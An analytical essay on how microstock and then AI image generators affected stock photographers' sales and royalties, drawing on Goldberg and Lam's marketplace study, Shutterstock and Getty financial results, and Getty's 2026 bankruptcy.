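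These figures exclude the self-employed and count wages but not royalties, so they are a poor measure of what happened to stock photographers. A newspaper photographer who lost $5,000 a year in stock sales would appear in the survey with the same pay as before.

Broader counts that include self-employed photographers went up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the total at about 122,000 jobs in 2006, more than half of them self-employed. Its 2012–13 handbook entry, *Photographers*, listed 139,500 jobs for 2010, with 63% self-employed. By 2016 the total was 147,300 and the self-employed share was 68%. But these counts don't measure freelance income. They still included people who replaced stock royalties by photographing a few weddings, and people who went freelance after losing a staff job.

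In the same handbook entry, the Bureau blamed cheap digital cameras and the growing number of amateurs for limiting employment growth. A later edition, quoted by NANPA, added that online stock services were "possibly dampening demand for photographers".

### Microstock, the recession and print

Microstock probably doesn't explain the changes in salaried employment. The number of employed photographers rose by 15% between 2004 and 2007, while iStockphoto was growing very quickly, and fell by 12% between 2008 and 2011. The timing of that fall fits the recession much better than it fits the growth of microstock.

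The decline of print is clearest in publishing, where the number of employed photographers fell by 70%, from 6,610 in 2002 to 1,970 in 2019. Magazines carried 41% fewer advertising pages in 2009 than in 2000, which left less editorial space for photographs, and 428 magazines closed in 2009, according to a 2010 New York Times article reprinted by the Deccan Herald. However, publishing lost only 4,640 jobs, while the industry category that includes photographic studios lost 12,780. That was slightly more than the overall decline, because some other industries added photographers. Many studio photographers take portraits, so neither print nor stock photography accounts for all of the studio category's loss.

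Stock royalties, by contrast, were already falling for some photographers before the recession, as Harmel's accounts show, and they stayed low long after it ended. Microstock was still small in 2005, so it can't explain all of Harmel's loss either. Harmel told Howe that iStockphoto had put pressure on prices but couldn't be called the culprit. The growth of ordinary royalty-free collections probably contributed by giving buyers many more pictures to choose from.

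The effects of the recession and microstock after 2008 cannot be separated exactly, partly because, as Pickerell suggests, the recession itself pushed buyers towards microstock. Many of those buyers had no reason to return to the old prices when their budgets recovered, so the recession may have sped up a move that microstock made permanent.

### Who gained

Amateurs gained access to a market that had barely been open to them. D. Sharon Pruitt, a mother of six in Utah, put holiday photographs taken with a $99 camera on the photo-sharing site Flickr and later received a contract from Getty. Her cheques sometimes paid for a family dinner and sometimes almost covered the mortgage, according to the Deccan Herald. Getty licensed 1.4 million commercial stock pictures in 2005 and 22 million in 2009, and its chief executive, Jonathan Klein, said that all the growth came from its "user-generated business".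 A few amateurs and part-timers earned more than pocket money. O'Reilly's *How to Make Dollars from Cents*, a chapter in a microstock handbook, describes how its writer reached about $750 a month across five sites within two years.

Small businesses could now afford pictures that had been too expensive for them, and the platforms' owners gained most. Shutterstock had always charged low prices, and its founder, Jon Oringer, held 45% of the company in May 2020. Pickerell valued the stake at a little over $600 million, down from more than $1 billion at its peak.

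The agencies defend low prices by saying that the old business was a small group of suppliers serving few customers at high prices. Pickerell, who often criticises the agencies, largely confirms this description. He writes that most professionals and agencies in the 1990s ignored people who wanted pictures but had little to spend. He also argues that Getty could not have prevented the collapse, which he attributes to the internet, amateurs, better cameras and Shutterstock's low prices. Shutterstock chose those prices, although a rival might well have made the same decision.

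This defence is stronger for low prices than for low royalty rates, because small buyers benefit from a one-dollar picture whether the photographer gets 50 cents of it or 15. In its *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ*, Shutterstock justifies the 2020 scale differently. It cites competition from cheaper and free pictures, and argues that paying by lifetime earnings had rewarded long service more than work that customers currently wanted. The company acknowledges that some payments are lower than before. According to Pickerell, Shutterstock made the change because it had doubled its collection in two years without increasing its quarterly sales, and had few ways left to raise profits except paying its suppliers less.

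## A stock image marketplace that admitted generated images

In December 2022, the stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied announced that it would admit generated images and required contributors to label them. It also barred generated images that showed real brands or illustrated the news, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam estimate that contributors then published about a fifth fewer human-made images and that sales of human-made images fell by about a third, even though total sales grew.

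### Markets defined by keyword

A picture of a tennis ball doesn't compete with one of an angry driver, so Goldberg and Lam treat each search keyword as a separate market. They started from a keyword such as "road rage", followed the library's suggestions for related keywords until the suggestions began to repeat, and kept keywords with fewer than 10,000 images. This gave them 1,841 markets containing almost 3.3 million images from about 62,000 contributors. Only 8% of the images appeared in more than one market.

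Of these markets, 395 are brand names such as Starbucks or Chanel. Generated images could not enter them, so they serve as the unaffected group in a difference-in-differences comparison. Before the announcement, branded and open markets each had about ten active contributors and 40 new images a month, but about 82% of new images sold in branded markets, against 24% in open ones. Sales in the two groups had moved together beforehand, but the large gap in sales rates makes it less certain that they would have continued to do so without generated images.

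Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times, so they count each sold image as one sale in its month of publication. Most images in the library never sell, and those that do usually sell within a few months.

Goldberg and Lam used a Google model to compare the pictures themselves. The model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of more than 1,000 numbers, and pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. A market's centre is the average embedding of its older images. The cosine of the angle between a new image's embedding and that centre measures how similar the image is to those already on sale. They measured variety as the spread of these cosines among the images published in one month.

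Goldberg and Lam measured quality by predicting whether an image would sell. They trained a statistical model on images from before the policy change, so "quality" means resemblance to what buyers chose then. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model ranks the sold one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Costly search and congestion

More pictures make a library more attractive to search, but they also make it less likely that a buyer will come across any particular one. Goldberg and Lam call the second effect congestion. In their model, a potential buyer first decides whether searching is worth the effort, then looks at one randomly chosen image and buys it if it suits. Total sales are:

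*sales = potential buyers × (r + βM) × r*

Here *r* is the average chance that an image suits the buyer who sees it, *M* is the number of images divided by the most that sellers could supply, and *β* is the value buyers place on a large selection. The term in brackets is the fraction of potential buyers who search.

Suppose there are 4,000 potential buyers, sellers can supply at most 5,000 images, and *β* is one. With 1,000 images and a 25% chance that each image suits a buyer, 1,800 people search and 450 buy. If the library grows to 2,000 images of the same quality, 2,600 people search and 650 buy. Sales rise by 44%, but sales per 100 images fall from 45 to 32.5.

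If the new images are bad enough to pull the average chance below about 19%, total sales fall even though the library is larger. If they are good enough to raise it above about 31%, both total sales and sales per image rise. Between those two thresholds, total sales rise but sales per image fall, and Goldberg and Lam conclude that this is what happened.

In the model, each potential seller has one cost for making a picture by hand and another for generating it. As generating becomes cheaper, people who are good at it enter the market, and conventional sellers leave once their expected sales no longer cover their costs.

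### Sellers, images and sales

Some photographers left before they faced much competition from generated images. In the first six months after the announcement, the number of contributors publishing human-made images fell by 16% and their output by 14%. They may have expected to lose sales, or objected to the policy. Photographers have also withdrawn over AI when they faced no competition from generated images. This happened at the free library Unsplash, which released 25,000 images for AI training in 2020. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study by Staub, Peukert and colleagues, who found that photographers with work in the release uploaded less and left more often than others.

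The next table gives the estimated changes from the seventh month on. Its last column comes from an abstract of the revised paper in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Monthly outcome in open markets | Introduction to the 2025 paper | 2025 regression tables, converted to percentages | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −23% | −22% | −29% |
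| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | about −800 images | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | no figure | −32% | −28% |
| Quality of new images | +2% | +0.9% | +10% |

The first two columns differ partly because the regressions use logarithms. A coefficient of 0.786 for new images means their number was multiplied by e^0.786, or 2.19, an increase of 119%. The introduction's 78% and 39% appear to be coefficients read directly as percentages. Its figure of 800 fewer human-made images a month also looks too low, because when Goldberg and Lam ran the regression on plain counts, they found a loss of about six images a month per market, or nearly 9,000 across all open markets.

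Estimates of the fall in human-made sales vary less than estimates of the growth in total sales. Most estimates of the fall are between 28% and 41%, with a low of about 15% and a high of about 44%. The estimated growth in total sales was 82% in the revised paper, but 13% when Goldberg and Lam spread sales over the months after publication, and 26% when they compared each open market with a branded one of similar size.

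Sales counts also allow a rough split between substitution and market expansion. In each market, total sales rose by about 3.4 a month while human-made sales fell by 3.5, so buyers bought about seven generated images a month. About half of those purchases would not otherwise have happened, although the estimate for total sales is imprecise. The other half matches the loss of human-made sales, but not all of that loss is substitution, because buyers could not have chosen pictures that departing photographers never published.

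The introduction says variety increased by 28% to 35%, but the tables imply that new images became 2.8% to 3.5% less similar to the old ones, so the introduction's figures probably have a misplaced decimal point. The direct measure of variety rose by about 6%. The revised paper describes this variety less favorably because it finds that generated images cluster tightly together, which may limit their value to buyers. Human creators meanwhile moved into niches.

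*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* reports a similar shift on the art site Pixiv, where the 15% of illustrators most exposed to generated content began avoiding the tags that AI users favoured. It estimates that illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and by 14.3% for illustrators who linked to commercial pages. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators adopted AI.

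### Fewer sales per image

Before the change, an average open market had about 37 new images and eight sales a month, or 21.5 sales per 100 images. The converted estimates imply 82 images and 12 sales a month after the change, or 14.5 sales per 100 images, a fall of about a third. The revised estimates imply a smaller fall of 23%.

Generated images did not account for all of this decline. Sales of human-made images fell faster than the number of those images, so sales per image dropped by about 15% on either set of estimates. Goldberg and Lam treat this as strong evidence of substitution because the predicted quality of human-made images had risen slightly.

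Sales per seller held up better because fewer sellers remained. The 2025 estimates imply that the average contributor of human-made images sold about 12% less, and the 2026 estimates imply almost no change. Established photographers may still have lost more sales than these averages suggest, because the average would have risen as people who sold little left.

Goldberg says in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". The rise in predicted quality supports this, but some of those who left had been substantial sellers. Goldberg and Lam measured concentration by squaring each seller's percentage of a market's sales and adding the results. Among human-made images, this index rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400, so a smaller group of people was making a larger share of the remaining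 sales.

### Pictures of people and niche subjects

Goldberg and Lam also estimated the effects separately for markets that mostly contain pictures of people, and for markets above and below the median size of 374 images. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients in the same way as before.

| Type of market | New images | New human-made images | Total sales | Human-made sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
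| Pictures of people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |
| Other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |
| Small markets | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
| Large markets | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |

Photographers of people kept up their output better than other photographers, but not their sales. Goldberg and Lam suggest that legal releases, which are people's written permission to use their likeness, helped these photographers. A release gives buyers a security that a generated face may lack. But hiring models is expensive, so people who generate such pictures have a large cost advantage, which may explain why so many entered the market.

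Releases may protect photographers less than this suggests. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, which applied to its stock library in June 2026, a contributor needs a release if a generated picture shows an identifiable real person. If the people are invented, the contributor only has to tick a box saying so.

The estimates imply that generated images made up about two thirds of new images in small markets and three fifths in large ones. The share was higher in small markets because more generated images arrived, not because more human-made ones disappeared. Goldberg and Lam describe niche production in their introduction as tipping "almost completely", which is stronger than these numbers support. They also report that human-made images were still 64% of monthly output after the change, although that average may include the months before generated images were officially allowed.

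High production costs probably kept the small markets small. A photographer has little reason to arrange an expensive shoot for a subject that few people search for, but anyone can generate an image of it for a few cents. Sales in small markets rose by nearly two thirds, so buyers had apparently wanted a better selection. Large markets already had many competing photographers, and more of them gave up.

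### Prices, incomes and missing buyers

Because the library charges the same price for every image, the study can't detect the kind of drop in prices that cut stock photographers' royalties after 2000. Letting prices vary would not necessarily help photographers. Goldberg and Lam point out that lower prices for generated images would attract more buyers, while higher prices would encourage people to generate more of them.

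The study also counts sellers and sales but doesn't measure income, and many contributors sell the same pictures through several libraries. Bauernschmitt (2026), in *Image Market*, surveyed 281 professional photographers in Germany, and those who earned mainly from archive sales reported their largest income losses at stock agencies. The photographers chose whether to take part, so those who lost income may be overrepresented.

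Customers who cancelled their subscriptions to generate pictures themselves are even harder to detect. If they stopped buying both branded and unbranded images, sales fell in both groups, and the difference-in-differences comparison cancelled out the shared loss. Sales growth was measured relative to the branded markets, so it could appear even if total sales were falling. According to a quotation posted by Pieter12 on a photography forum, Adobe's president, David Wadhwani, said in 2026 that the company's traditional stock business had declined more steeply than expected.

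Spillovers could also bias the results. If photographers moved from open markets to branded ones, the decline in open markets would look too large. Goldberg and Lam repeated the comparison, giving more weight to branded markets whose images looked least like those in the open market. The estimated loss of human-made images fell from 20% to 13%, and the estimated loss of sales of human-made images fell from 32% to about 15%, as we would expect if some photographers had moved to branded markets with similar images.

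Incorrect labels would bias the estimates in the other direction, because a generated image without a label counts as human-made. Goldberg and Lam consider the labels accurate because the library uses people and software to check for such images, and can suspend an account and remove all its pictures. Users of other collections are less confident. A designer interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) described "an abundance of AI artwork trying to pass as not-AI" on image platforms. A customer reports in the Adobe forum discussion *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use* that at least three of ten items downloaded for a video turned out to be generated.

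### How much of each library is generated

Almost all the generated images in the large stock libraries are on Adobe Stock. The table shows Bauernschmitt's counts from the libraries' websites on 9 March 2026.

| Library | Total images | Generated images | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | 894.4 million | 432.5 million | 48% |
| Shutterstock | 542.9 million | 9.1 million | 1.7% |
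| Getty Images | 273.3 million | excluded from the count | – |

Twelve of the smaller German agencies in Bauernschmitt's survey reported the size of their collections, and only 3,050 of their 20.7 million images were generated.

In May 2023, 8.5 million of Adobe Stock's images, or 2.5%, were generated, according to counts by the photographer Robert Kneschke in PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The share had reached 15% a year later, according to Shotkit's *Is AI replacing stock photos*, and nearly 48% by April 2025. Adobe disputes the percentage that PetaPixel published.

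The share then barely moved for a year. Adobe Stock added about 120 million generated images, but images without an AI label grew by about the same number, from 342 million to 462 million, after hardly growing in the previous two years. This sudden growth may appear in the figures because Kneschke and Bauernschmitt counted different kinds of files. Some of the new images may also be generated ones that nobody labelled.

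These shares measure the images on offer, not sales. An image that costs almost nothing to make is worth uploading even if it is unlikely to sell, so generated images could make up half of a library but a much smaller share of its sales.

Most of the difference between the libraries comes from their rules. In 2022, Shutterstock announced that it would ban uploads made with outside generators while working with OpenAI on generated images of its own, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). Adobe lets contributors upload generated images but forbids them to name artists, real people or fictional characters in their prompts, or to imply that a picture shows an actual news event. Adobe (2024) promised stricter moderation of artists' names.

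Adobe's labelling rule depends on how much the generator changed. Contributors must label a photograph if they used AI to add a person, animal or object, or to recolour the main subject. They don't have to label it if they only extended the background or removed a distracting passer-by. Images classed as "human-made" on Adobe Stock can therefore include photographs that a generator partly altered.

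The surge in submissions eventually affected people who had never used a generator. Adobe Stock accepted more than 29 million generated images a month in early 2025, and new pictures sometimes waited over two months for publication instead of a few days. One contributor's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 20% or less, and Adobe's stated reason for the rejections was always that the collection already had similar images. Adobe (2025) then introduced weekly submission limits based partly on each contributor's past sales and acceptance rate. Newer contributors complained that this made it harder to build a portfolio.

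### What an AI label does to buyers

People often say they value a picture less once they know a machine made it. Consumers in a study described by ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) valued human-made art more highly. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit works they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. It cites earlier evidence that viewers rate a work lower after learning that it is AI-made, but has no data on purchases.

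People may rate a work lower without being willing to pay less for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as either human or AI writing, and measured how much money or work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their ratings, but not the money or work they would give or the time they spent reading. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The experiment tested stories rather than images, but it is a reason for caution in predicting sales from opinions about AI art.

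Demand for a news outlet was more closely related to whether readers thought its picture was generated than to whether it actually was. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching generated image, sometimes with a credit or an AI label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. Demand was about ten percentage points lower among people who thought the image was generated, even when they had seen the real photograph. The experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its pictures.

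Most buyers at a stock library are businesses choosing pictures for other people to look at, and they may care less than an art lover would about who made a picture. In Goldberg and Lam's data, they bought generated images in large numbers despite the labels. Some customers object, however. In *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a user on Adobe's forum describes cancelling a free trial because most of the images were generated, and says there was no point paying $30 a month for something they could make themselves. Adobe offers a filter that hides images labelled as generated, but another customer in the same discussion still found mostly generated illustrations with it on.

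## Getty Images and Shutterstock, 2022 to 2026

Goldberg and Lam could not count the customers who stopped buying stock pictures altogether, but their departure shows up in the sales, downloads and customer numbers that Getty Images and Shutterstock publish. By the third quarter of 2026, Shutterstock's content sales were 19% lower than a year earlier because customers were downloading less. Getty's sales held up better, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after a failed merger and a series of lost lawsuits.

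For about three years after image generators reached the public, the two companies' total sales showed little sign of trouble. Getty Images (2025) reported that its revenue grew 0.8% in the first quarter of 2025 and its annual subscription revenue grew 5.4%. Shutterstock (2026) announced record revenue for 2025, up 6% from 2024. That growth came from its Data, Distribution, and Services division, which sells training data to AI developers, among other things. Its Content revenue, from licensing pictures and other material, was already falling and was down 11% in the last quarter of 2025.

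Shutterstock's figures from before July 2024 are hard to compare with later ones because it bought Envato, a subscription library of pictures, music and design templates, that month. The third quarters of 2024 and 2025 are a fairer comparison. Paid downloads barely changed between them, with Shutterstock reporting 112.3 million and then 111.7 million. Subscribers fell by 4% to 1.06 million, and revenue from them fell by 5%, before the steep decline that followed.

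### Shutterstock's revenue per download

Shutterstock (2026) reports that its content revenue fell by 12% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 17% in the second. In the third quarter it fell by 19%, and the number of subscribers fell to 890,000, according to *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The $202 million for the first quarter of 2025 is calculated from the reported 12% fall.

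| Quarter | Content revenue, 2025 and 2026 | Paid downloads, 2025 and 2026 | Revenue per download, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $202m, $178.1m | 120.9m, 104.1m | $1.67, $1.71 |
| Second | $199.8m, $165.7m | 112.6m, 98.7m | $1.77, $1.68 |
| Third | $194.4m, $158.1m | 111.7m, 90.9m | $1.74, $1.74 |

In the third quarter, content revenue fell by 18.7% and downloads fell by 18.6%, so the drop in downloads accounts for nearly all of the lost revenue. In the second quarter, revenue per download also fell, by about 5%. Over the first nine months, downloads fell by 15% and revenue per download by 1%.

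The company's definitions mostly support this calculation. Shutterstock (2026) excludes free trials, other free downloads, its Studios production business, and metadata delivered to data buyers from its download count. The count should therefore match content revenue fairly well, unless that revenue includes some Studios income.

With subscriptions, however, revenue per download depends on how many pictures subscribers download as well as on the plan's price. If a library cuts a monthly plan from $30 to $24 and each subscriber downloads eight pictures instead of ten, revenue per download stays at $3 despite the 20% price cut.

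There is no sign that this happened at Shutterstock. In the second quarter of 2026, its subscribers brought in $99.8 million, or about $105 each, compared with about $101 a year earlier. Downloads per subscriber fell only slightly, to about 102 in the third quarter from 105 the year before. Both per-subscriber figures are rough, because they use the number of subscribers on the last day of the quarter and some downloads come from other customers. But they suggest that the subscribers who stayed paid and downloaded about as much as before, and that Shutterstock lost volume mainly because it had fewer customers.

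Shutterstock also publishes its average revenue per customer, which rose 10%, from $266 to $292, in the year to June 2026. The company divides all of its revenue, including what AI developers pay for data, by its number of customers, so the rise does not necessarily mean that prices went up.

Most of the loss came from customers Shutterstock does not count as subscribers, whom it defines as customers who have bought a monthly product for at least three months in a row. Content revenue fell by $34.1 million in the second quarter, while revenue from subscribers fell by $8.2 million. If all subscriber revenue is content revenue, the other $25.9 million of the decline came from the remaining customers, including people in their first three months and people who buy pictures without a subscription. Their spending fell by 28%, compared with 8% for subscribers. This fits the company's explanation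 that it was signing up too few new customers.

After 2000, buyers licensed many more pictures at much lower prices, but at Shutterstock in 2026 they licensed fewer pictures while the average price stayed about the same. Further price cuts might not have helped much, because at half the price a download would still have cost as much as 25 small pictures from Nano Banana 2.1.

Even if the average price is stable, contributors earn less when their pictures sell less often. A contributor whose sales fell in line with the library's would have lost almost a fifth of their downloads in a year. Under Shutterstock's 2020 royalty scale, contributors with fewer downloads spend more of each year at the low rates, so their royalties can fall by a larger percentage than their sales.

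Shutterstock's total revenue fell by 33% in the third quarter, with revenue in its data division down 76%. The company also reported a net loss of $197.8 million, which came from a non-cash write-down of $203.3 million in goodwill, the amount a company has paid for other businesses beyond the value of their identifiable assets. The fall in total revenue and the net loss are therefore weak evidence of how picture sales changed.

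### Getty's creative and editorial sales

Getty divides its picture business into creative, which is ordinary stock for advertising and design, and editorial, which covers news, sport and entertainment. In the second quarter of 2026, creative revenue fell by 2.6% to $127.4 million and editorial revenue rose by 9.2% to $96.5 million, according to Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026). Excluding the effect of exchange rates, creative revenue fell by 4.3% and editorial revenue rose by 7.6%.

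Getty's total revenue fell by 2.5%, or about $6 million, because a small category of other revenue shrank by $10.5 million. Creative and editorial pictures together brought in almost $5 million more than before.

Generated content should hurt editorial sales less than creative sales, because a generator can illustrate an idea such as teamwork but cannot photograph last night's match. A difference-in-differences comparison could therefore treat editorial as the unaffected group, although the parallel trends assumption is unlikely to hold. The men's football World Cup began in June 2026 and probably lifted editorial sales, and newspapers and broadcasters have different budgets from advertisers. Subtracting the 9.2% change in editorial sales from the −2.6% change in creative sales gives an estimated effect on creative sales of about −12 percentage points. This suggests that the two markets have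 diverged, but the size of the estimate deserves little weight.

The next table shows Getty's customer figures for the twelve months to June.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who made a purchase | 707,000 | 636,000 | −10.0% |
| Annual subscribers | 321,000 | 240,000 | −25.2% |
| Paid downloads | 93 million | 90 million | −2.8% |
| Revenue retained from annual subscribers | 93.4% | 88.4% | −5 points |
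| Images in the collection | 591 million | 625 million | +5.7% |

Getty lost a quarter of its annual subscribers but only 3% of its paid downloads, so most of those who left must have downloaded little, unless other customers made up the difference. Annual subscriptions brought in 58.8% of total revenue in the second quarter, up from 53.5%, which implies that subscription revenue grew by about 7%. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said online sales at iStock (formerly iStockphoto) and sales to advertising agencies were under pressure, while business with large companies grew.

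Revenue per download would be misleading for Getty because its revenue includes editorial subscriptions, some bulk deals and an agreement with Amazon, but its count of paid downloads does not. The count also covers a whole year, so a sharp fall in the latest quarter would hardly show. Even so, Getty's downloads clearly held up better than Shutterstock's, which fell by 13% in the first half of 2026 alone.

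The average contributor's position worsened by more than the 3% fall in downloads suggests, because the collection kept growing and paid downloads per image fell by about 8%. The same thing happened at Getty after 2006, but more severely.

### Why customers may have left

The simplest explanation is that customers now generate pictures they used to license. In *Getty Images Chapter 11*, a trade press article from October 2026, Stout says AI is eroding the low end of the market and has badly hurt iStock and every other business that relies on generic pictures. Stout adds that image generators first had to get past early mistakes, such as hands with six fingers. This may partly explain why sales took so long to fall.

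The competition seems to come mainly from outside the libraries. Shutterstock's collection contains too few generated images to have displaced many human-made pictures. Adobe, which accepts generated images, has also reported lower stock sales. Libraries with opposite policies on generated content lost sales at about the same time, as we would expect if their customers were making pictures elsewhere.

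Many customers already have an image generator, because programs such as Photoshop and Canva now include one. A café owner who pays for design software can make a picture for a menu without a second subscription. Customers who need only a few pictures a year have the most to gain from dropping a stock subscription, which fits the pattern at Getty, which lost many subscribers but few downloads. But the same pattern could arise if small customers switched to free libraries such as Unsplash, one of the largest, which Getty owns.

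The libraries have also added image generators. Getty trained its generator on pictures it has permission to use, and promises customers that it will cover certain legal claims over the results. A customer who switches to this tool may keep subscribing but license fewer photographs, so photographers could lose licensing income without any drop in the number of subscribers.

AI answers in search engines may also keep new customers from reaching the libraries. Someone searching for a picture of a solar farm used to get a page of links, often including several stock libraries. An AI system can now answer directly, show a picture or generate one, so the person may never visit a library. This would mostly reduce sales to new customers, since existing subscribers already know where to go. Shutterstock's difficulty in finding new customers is consistent with this explanation, but its second-quarter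 results do not give the reasons fewer people signed up, so the size of the effect is unknown.

AI answers may also reduce picture sales indirectly. Blogs and news sites that depend on search engines lose visitors when people read an AI answer instead, which leaves the sites with less advertising income to spend on pictures. Schrader (2026), in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*, reports that Getty has responded by signing deals to display its photographs inside ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity. The deals show the pictures to people who no longer visit Getty's site, but someone who sees a photograph in an answer has not bought a licence to use it.

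Lost search traffic can't be the only cause, because established customers are also spending less. Getty's annual subscribers spent 88.4% of what they had spent the year before, down from 93.4%. They already knew the library, so they must have left or spent less for some other reason.

Getty has a separate problem with advertising agencies, which need fewer pictures when they lose clients, even if nobody at the agency uses an image generator. Generators could still be part of the cause if the clients left because they could make their own advertisements. Getty's figures do not show how much of the agencies' decline happened this way.

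Shutterstock's decline may also have causes besides generated images. The company spent 16% less on sales and marketing in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which could by itself reduce the number of new customers. It also paid $35 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into how it signed up subscribers and handled cancellations. If it made cancelling easier as a result, some subscribers who no longer wanted the service would have left. For much of this period Shutterstock was also waiting to merge with Getty, which may have delayed other plans. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes from the effect of image generators, and the company's accounts alone don't contain enough information to do so.

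### The failed merger and Getty's debts

Getty, the largest stock agency, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 21, 2026. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while a court supervises a plan to reduce its debts. Stout concludes that AI made business harder for Getty, but that debt pushed it into bankruptcy.

Getty told the court that three factors outside its daily business had caused its difficulties. Former warrant holders had won more than $200 million in judgments and interest, the $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock had collapsed, and Getty owed about $239 million a year in debt payments. It said the trends at iStock and among advertising agencies "are manageable and would not alone have necessitated" the bankruptcy, according to Schrader.

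Getty issued warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price, in the deal that took it public. It then prevented some investors from using them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty Images Ordered to Pay $7.8 Million to Two Warrant Holders* (2025). In a larger case, an appeal court upheld awards of $36.9 million to Alta Partners and $51 million to another investor, CRCM, plus 9% annual interest, as Reuters' *Getty Images Ordered to Pay $87.9 Million in Warrant Litigation Judgment* reports. Getty paid the two investors $110.9 million, including interest, in April 2026 and borrowed $120 million the same day, partly to make the payment. In July, a New York judge ordered it to pay other former holders another $67.8 million plus interest, and Getty appealed.

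The merger had raised Getty's interest costs before it fell through. Getty had agreed with Shutterstock that none of its debts would fall due before 2028, so it had to replace $300 million of notes due in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty Blocks Creditor Boycotts in Bond Exchange Tied to Merger* (2025). The interest rate was 9.75% on the old notes and 14% on the new ones, according to Milbank (2025), a law firm that worked on the exchange.

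Getty also borrowed $628.4 million at 10.5% to finance the merger. It had to pay interest even while the money was in escrow, an account reserved for the merger.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority would approve the merger only if Shutterstock sold its editorial business. Getty rejected that condition and ended the agreement on July 7, 2026, having spent about $60.4 million on the merger by the end of June. It then used the money in escrow to repay the $628.4 million, but it still had to pay its other debts without the help of a merged company.

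Getty's accounts allow a rough test of its claim that weak sales alone would not have caused the bankruptcy. The best available measure of the cash its business produced is adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, minus capital spending. The table compares this measure with interest expense for the second quarter of each year.

| Second quarter | Earnings after capital spending | Interest expense | Difference |
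|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.8 million | $36.6 million | +$15.2 million |
| 2026 | $48.4 million | $57.3 million | −$8.9 million |

The rise in interest hurt the business far more in 2026 than the fall in earnings did, whether or not generators caused that fall. Earnings at their 2025 level would still have been $5.5 million less than the 2026 interest, while the weaker 2026 earnings would have covered interest at its 2025 level with almost $12 million left over.

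About $16.5 million of the interest in the 2026 quarter was on the merger loan that Getty repaid in July. Without that loan, the business could have narrowly covered its interest of about $41 million, but not the warrant payments as well. Getty had only $51.6 million in cash at the end of June, and in July it drew the last $30 million available under its credit facility. It then used a 30-day grace period to put off interest payments due on September 1, as Octus' *Getty Images Elects to Rely on 30-Day Grace Periods* reports.

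The comparison covers only one year and may understate AI's effect. Creative revenue fell by just $3.4 million in the quarter, but growth among large companies offset some of the losses at iStock. AI may also have affected the cost of the debt. A lender who expects generators to shrink Getty's business will demand a higher interest rate or refuse to lend, and 14% is a rate for a risky borrower. But Getty already had a lot of debt, which would have worried lenders anyway.

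Getty also had a reason to play down its weak sales, since it needed creditors and a judge to believe that the business would recover once its debts were lower. Getty itself said only that the trends would not "alone" have led to bankruptcy, and it lists generative AI among the risks to its business in its quarterly report. Still, the figures mostly support its account. The bankruptcy is evidence of the harm that expensive borrowing and lost lawsuits can do to a company with shrinking sales in part of its business, but it is poor evidence of how much generators have reduced demand for photographs. Shutterstock's downloads are a better guide to that.

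### Contributors' royalties and the court case

Photographers had reason to worry about the filing, because a bankrupt company's suppliers often wait for money they are owed and may never receive all of it. Getty, which has more than 600,000 contributors, emailed them on the day it filed to say that their agreements and royalty rates would not change. It told them to expect that month's royalties by October 30 and said they did not need to do anything.

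Under the plan, investors would bear most of the losses. Holders of $270 million in unsecured notes would share about $170.2 million in cash, or 63% of what Getty owes them. Shareholders would get nothing. The Getty family and the investment company Koch Equity Development would invest up to $533 million and own the company, apart from up to 10% of the shares reserved for managers. Getty says the plan would remove more than $500 million of debt.

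Contributors would thus keep their royalty rates, but their income could fall. Those who sell mainly through iStock still face the loss of small customers, and the new owners could change the terms later. Contributors who cover sport and news are better placed, since Getty's editorial sales are growing. Stout expects the company to rely on editorial work once it is private.

Getty had agreed on the main terms with its major lenders before it filed. Lenders with about 90% of its secured debt and holders of about 83% of its unsecured notes had promised to vote for the plan. On October 23, the court gave interim approval to a $143 million loan from a Koch affiliate to keep Getty running during the case. Getty drew $85 million that day, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Discloses $143 Million Chapter 11 Loan After $85 Million Draw* (2026). Another $28 million depends on the court's final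 approval, and the remaining $30 million depends on further conditions.

In November, a group of shareholders asked the judge to refuse that final approval. They argued that the loan was designed to hand control to the Getty and Koch families and leave minority investors with nothing, according to Law360's *Getty Investors Say Ch. 11 Loan Locks In Insider Takeover*. Creditors had until November 30 to vote on the plan, which takes effect only if the court confirms it. Getty expected to finish the process by the end of 2026, and the loan is due by January 31, 2027.

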